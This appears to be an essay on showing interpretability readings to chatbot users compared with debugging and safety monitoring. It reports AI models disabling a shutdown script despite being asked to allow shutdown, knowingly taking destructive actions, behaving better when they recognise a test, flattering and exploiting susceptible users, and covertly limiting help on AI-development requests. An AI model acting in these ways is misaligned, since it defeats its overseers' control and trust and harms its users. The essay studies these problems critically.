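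Some evidence suggests that people can gain such an advantage. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that can reveal information a model hides or fails to report, including secret hints and concepts that researchers had implanted. But a readout keeps its advantage only while no part of training depends on it. Participants at the 2025 workshop also worried that models might start hiding their biases once they detected that they were under scrutiny.

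The social norm is the weakest part of the reply because it conflicts with the purpose of the display. In the essay, the user is supposed to clarify her age when a reading wavers between "adult" and "child". She would naturally do that by writing "you seem to think I'm a child", which tells the chatbot what the display shows. If the company later trains on that conversation, the training data will include the reading. It would be safer to send corrections through separate controls and remove mentions of readings from training data than to rely on millions of users never to reveal them to the chatbot.

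### Would a fully informed user endorse it?

A good user model helps a chatbot earn high ratings both by being useful and by exploiting what users can't judge. Choi and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for separating the two: a personalised behaviour is likely legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The rule works well in clear cases. A tourist in Paris would endorse being told the euro exchange rate, but the airline customer wouldn't agree to lose $270 because she had mentioned that she was poor.

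In harder cases, the answer depends on what "fully informed" includes. The susceptible users in the therapy experiment rated encouragement highly, and they might endorse it even if a panel told them that the chatbot had singled them out as easily influenced. To reject it, they might also have to understand what the drugs would do to them, but then the test would depend on the judgment of an imagined, wiser person whom nobody can ask. Disclosure isn't enough to inform someone, either. The participant who knew about the heart-rate sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot used it.

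A user may endorse a system's behaviour because the system has manipulated her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards what serves its own objectives. After a year with a shopping assistant that praises expensive brands, a user may sincerely endorse its recommendations. Asking her what she wants before she starts using it avoids this problem, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and a test based only on their original preferences would count all learning as manipulation.

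The rule also fails if a company treats users' endorsement as a requirement. A 14-year-old who knows exactly why a chatbot refuses to discuss certain topics with minors may still object, but the restriction can be legitimate anyway. Endorsement is also a poor test when the behaviour affects other people. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with her partner might happily endorse a chatbot that always takes her side, even though some of the harm falls on her partner.

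A company could approximate the test by showing volunteers a personalised and a non-personalised answer to the same question, along with the assumption behind the difference and any commercial goal. It could ask which answer they would want, then ask again after they have seen how the advice turned out. If most people reject the personalised answer, the company has a strong reason to remove it unless it protects a child or someone else. If most people accept it, the company still has to look at who objects and who came to harm, because a chatbot that exploits 2 percent of its users could easily get majority approval.

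## Informing users compared with debugging and safety oversight

The few people a chatbot exploits may be the least likely to notice, so someone else, most likely an engineer or a safety team member, has to look for the fault across many conversations. They could use the same probe that drives a user's dashboard, but they need different things from it than users do because they can respond to the result in other ways.

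| | Informing users | Debugging | Safety oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the result | The person in the conversation | Engineers working on the model or a product built with it | Safety staff, sometimes outside evaluators |
| What they can do | Correct an assumption, check a claim, ignore the answer | Change the training data, the instructions or the tests | Block a reply, investigate an account, delay a release |
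| How accurate it must be | Right about this conversation | Good enough to suggest an experiment | Able to catch rare harms with very few false alarms |
| What an error costs | A needless correction, or trust in a bad answer | Time spent on a false lead | An innocent user blocked, or a dangerous model released |
| Who checks it | The user, for facts about herself | The engineer, by testing a repair | Mostly the company that built the model |

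### The case for users

Viégas holds that interpretability must reach lay users as well as experts. The best reason for this is that users know things about themselves that experts don't. If the 45-year-old teacher gets savings advice meant for a teenager, a safety team could read the whole conversation and find nothing wrong, but she can see the mistake and correct it before acting on the advice.

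Safety doesn't always require giving lay users access, though. An engineer who repairs a fault makes the chatbot safer even for people who have never seen a dashboard. The claim that users need access is more convincing when the chatbot is mistaken about one person, because the company can't recognise such mistakes from its records.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that the chatbot explain itself over several turns, which is more ambitious than showing users a gauge. The chatbot would work out what the user understands and where she is confused, then choose its next explanation accordingly. They worry most about lay people, because technologies that people can't understand have often deepened social divides.

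This method depends on the user model. A chatbot that mistakes the teacher for a teenager would also explain itself as if to a teenager. A dashboard could reveal that mistake, so the two proposals would probably work better together.

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach needs a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think direct inspection of the internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Their approach is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and two people who ask about the same behaviour may have very different conversations. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end of each conversation, so that people can compare and criticise the summaries. Someone would still have to check the summaries against other evidence, because chatbots' reports about their own states are often unreliable.

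### Debugging needs one good lead

An engineer can use a reading that is often wrong, because she can test it by changing something and seeing whether the fault goes away.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a good example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

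The 8 percent figure is rough. The real rate could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. But the engineers didn't need a precise number to learn that their tests no longer measured what they were supposed to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a more controlled exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can help, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them.

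Engineers can now read some evidence from inside a model as ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so.

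The training rewards reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true statements, so a fluent description may still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. A user who saw such a description beside her conversation would have no independent way to check it.

Engineers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". They started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

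Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, seems to have had a different problem. Anthropic (2026) reports in the model's system card, a document on its tests and risks, that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. A clearer instruction repaired Gemini's behaviour, but it might do less for a model that already represents the action as forbidden. Engineers would then have more reason to examine whether training rewarded finishing the task by any means. Internal evidence is most useful for debugging when similar behaviour can have different causes that need different repairs.

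### Safety oversight needs a trustworthy "nothing found"

Amodei makes the best case for using interpretability for safety. A developer who worries about deception can't rely on a model's outward behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well when it expected someone to check. Developers can also find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He compares the goal to a medical scan that would detect many problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would correct these problems and then scan the model again. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

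A scan of this kind must cover more of the model than a debugging tool does. An engineer needs only one true finding, but a safety team that approves a release relies on the scan finding no problems, which means little if the scan covers only part of the model. Amodei writes that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the features found represent at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts.

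The DeepMind team concluded in 2025 that a near-complete understanding still felt far out of reach. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, prefers to combine several imperfect methods. He told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works, and that safety needs several different sources of confidence.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards fit that description better than they fit the medical scan. The April card for Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Developers were clearly using internal readings as one of several kinds of evidence before releasing leading commercial models.

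For Claude Mythos 5.2's November card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

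LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection because the audit overstates the model's safety if awareness made it behave better, though awareness could also have changed choices unrelated to safety. The card lacks a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without the signal, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment provided.

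Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed how well it could do AI research. METR had ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR had much more internal information for a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so closer access is possible. But an outside evaluator needs to repeat a company's readings of its own models, and would need the activations to do so.

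### One alarm in eleven

Safety teams also monitor models after release, when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are harmful. It catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of alarms that are right = 990 / 10,980 ≈ 9 percent

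The monitor raises 10,980 alarms, and about ten out of eleven are for harmless conversations. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99 percent of its alarms would be right, so a developer who reports only that test can give a very misleading impression of how the monitor will perform in use. For 90 percent of its alarms to be right in use, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 9,000 harmless conversations.

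Nine percent is good enough if a second system reads the transcript after each alarm. But if the company closed an account for every alarm, it would punish almost 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

If the second system keeps 95 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, about 940 true and 500 false alarms remain, so 65 percent are correct. But the company now misses about 60 harmful conversations instead of ten. The calculation assumes that the two systems make unrelated mistakes. A second probe on the same activations may well be misled by the same conversations, while a reader of the transcript probably has different weaknesses, which is a practical argument for Nanda's portfolio.

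### What a user can correct

False alarms matter much less when a gauge is shown to users than when it is used for debugging or safety oversight. Suppose 1,000 adults use a chatbot that mistakes 100 of them for minors, and an age gauge reports the chatbot's assumption correctly nine times out of ten.

| | Gauge shows "minor" | Gauge shows "adult" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assumes a minor | 90 | 10 |
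| Chatbot assumes an adult | 90 | 810 |

The gauge is wrong about 180 people, all of whom can see the error immediately and correct it in a few seconds. The chatbot was treating half of them as adults anyway, so they lose only those few seconds and perhaps some confidence in the display. If the company blocked people automatically, a monitor that was wrong in half of its alarms would be a serious problem, but users can tolerate that error rate in a display they can correct.

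The ten people in the top right corner are worse off. The gauge shows them "adult", which is true, but they get answers meant for a minor. They can't see what the chatbot has assumed about their age, so they have no reason to doubt the gauge. If the gauge matched the chatbot's assumption only 73 percent of the time, the rate Choi and colleagues measured for gender, there would be 27 such people.

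Users can't find this kind of error by comparing the display with what they know about themselves. Developers have to find it beforehand by comparing the display with the chatbot's answers, so a display for users needs the same sort of testing as debugging.

### Shared tools and limited effort

Choi and colleagues see the user model as useful to both users and developers. They suggest that a reliable reading of it could be shown to users, used to block personalisation based on traits they never meant to disclose, and used by developers to trace sycophancy.

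One of their examples is relevant to informing users, debugging and safety oversight. A chatbot that keeps track of what a user knows might give worse answers to people who are unlikely to check them. A user shown the reading "unlikely to check" would have a good reason to start checking. An engineer could measure how much answer quality falls as that reading rises. A safety team would want to know whether the model represents the worse answers as wrong, since that would make the behaviour look more like deception.

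The methods also overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation as well as a model's awareness of being tested. But the aims differ in whether anyone knows in advance what to look for. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into simpler features. They concluded that these are good for discovering something unexpected, but that researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it. Nanda (2025) made a similar point in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 case. The designer of an age gauge has a clear target and can use a probe, while an auditor looking for faults that nobody has thought of also needs tools for discovery.

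Researchers have limited time, so work on one aim leaves less time for the others. The DeepMind team now chooses problems that it considers critical to making very advanced AI go well, and measures progress on concrete tasks that stand in for that goal. It distinguishes this from applied interpretability, which starts from current real-world uses. A dashboard for ordinary users would mostly count as applied interpretability. The team admires some applied projects but doesn't prioritize them.

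One reader raised the opposite objection in the comments below the essay, saying that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact may miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the reader argued, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Neither the reader nor the team has dashboards in mind, and a funder persuaded by either could easily decide not to fund them.

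Informing users probably competes less with debugging and safety oversight than it may appear. The hard part of building a dashboard is getting readings that match the chatbot's behaviour, and developers need those readings for debugging anyway. Most of the additional work is interface design and user studies, which need people with different skills from those who audit models.

The DeepMind team judged its sparse autoencoders largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. Researchers who judge dashboards by how much people like them could make the same mistake.

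### What has to stay secret

A company has good reason to hide some safety readings from users, because attackers could use them to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Debugging creates no such conflict, because an engineer loses nothing if the public learns that a fault existed.

Anthropic took secrecy further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card on new measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Users would not find out when the measures affected them. Anthropic's reason for the measures was that recent models could speed up their own development. Willison reports in a later post that, after an outcry, Anthropic told WIRED it had made "the wrong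 tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

The base-rate example shows why users were right to object. If a company quietly weakened its chatbot's answers after each of those 10,980 alarms, 9,990 of the weaker answers would go to people with harmless requests. Those people might spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, and they couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know their answers had been weakened. Anthropic's error rates may be much lower than those in the example.

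A company can withhold the detector's probe weights, threshold and exact score and still tell the user that it has restricted an answer and how to challenge the decision. This notice gives an attacker a little information, about as much as an outright refusal does.

### Interfaces that return internal data

Anyone with enough computing power can record an open model's activations, but outside developers who use a closed model usually send text to the company and get only text back, so they can't build a dashboard from the activations. In their 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that companies return internal data along with the text. Developers who build on the model could then decide how to show it, whether on a web page or as a physical light on a voice assistant. They also note that plain text is appealing partly because it works almost anywhere, including in chat programs such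 as Slack, and a display has to compete with that convenience.

The essay doesn't specify which data to return. Raw activations would be the most useful for research but the least practical. LLaMa2Chat-13B produces 5,120 numbers per token in each of its 40 layers, so an answer of a few paragraphs (500 tokens) produces about 100 million numbers, or roughly 200 megabytes at two bytes each. Returning them would also give competitors a lot of information about how the model works.

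Finished readings, such as "adult: 80 percent", take up almost no space, but they limit outsiders to what the company chose to measure. As a compromise, the company could run probes that outsiders submit and return only the scores. It would have to limit the number of probes, because each score from a linear probe gives one equation about the activation. With scores from 5,120 linearly independent probes, an outsider could solve for all 5,120 numbers in the activation.

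Viégas and Wattenberg leave open whether the data should arrive in a separate stream or as markup inside the dialogue. A separate stream seems clearly better. A chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation as input for its next reply, so it would also receive any data in the dialogue unless the software removed that data each time. Users would then lose the informational advantage over the system that Viégas and Wattenberg hope to give them.

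### Dashboards as a basis for standards

In the 2025 version, Viégas and Wattenberg draw a comparison to speedometers and speed limits, then ask what limits people would accept for AI systems. They argue that society can hardly agree on limits while users can't see the systems' internal processes. This is a good reason to involve the public, because specialists can measure flattery but have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable.

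Amodei is more cautious about legislation. He thinks it is too early to require companies to scan their models, because it isn't clear what a law should tell them to do. He would require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 suggests that such a rule should also make companies report the effect on behaviour, because the 43 percent figure is hard to interpret without it.

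Sycophancy scores would be hard to regulate with something like a speed limit. Sixty kilometres per hour means the same in every car, but a sycophancy score depends on the chatbot, the layer and the example replies that researchers used to find the direction. Two chatbots with a score of 0.4 may therefore flatter their users to very different degrees. A legal limit on the score would also encourage companies to train against it, which could lower the score without reducing the flattery. A limit on behaviour would be safer, for example on how often a chatbot changes its answer to a factual question when the user states an opinion.

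A standard for the display itself would be easier to write, because it doesn't require agreement on how much a chatbot should adapt to its users. A testing body could keep a private set of conversations, ask follow-up questions in each one to establish how old the chatbot assumes the user is, and require an age gauge to match that assumption in, say, 95 percent of them. It could set the same minimum for each age group, so that a gauge couldn't pass by always showing "adult". The testers would need only the gauge's readings and the chatbot's answers, so a company could take part without releasing any activations.
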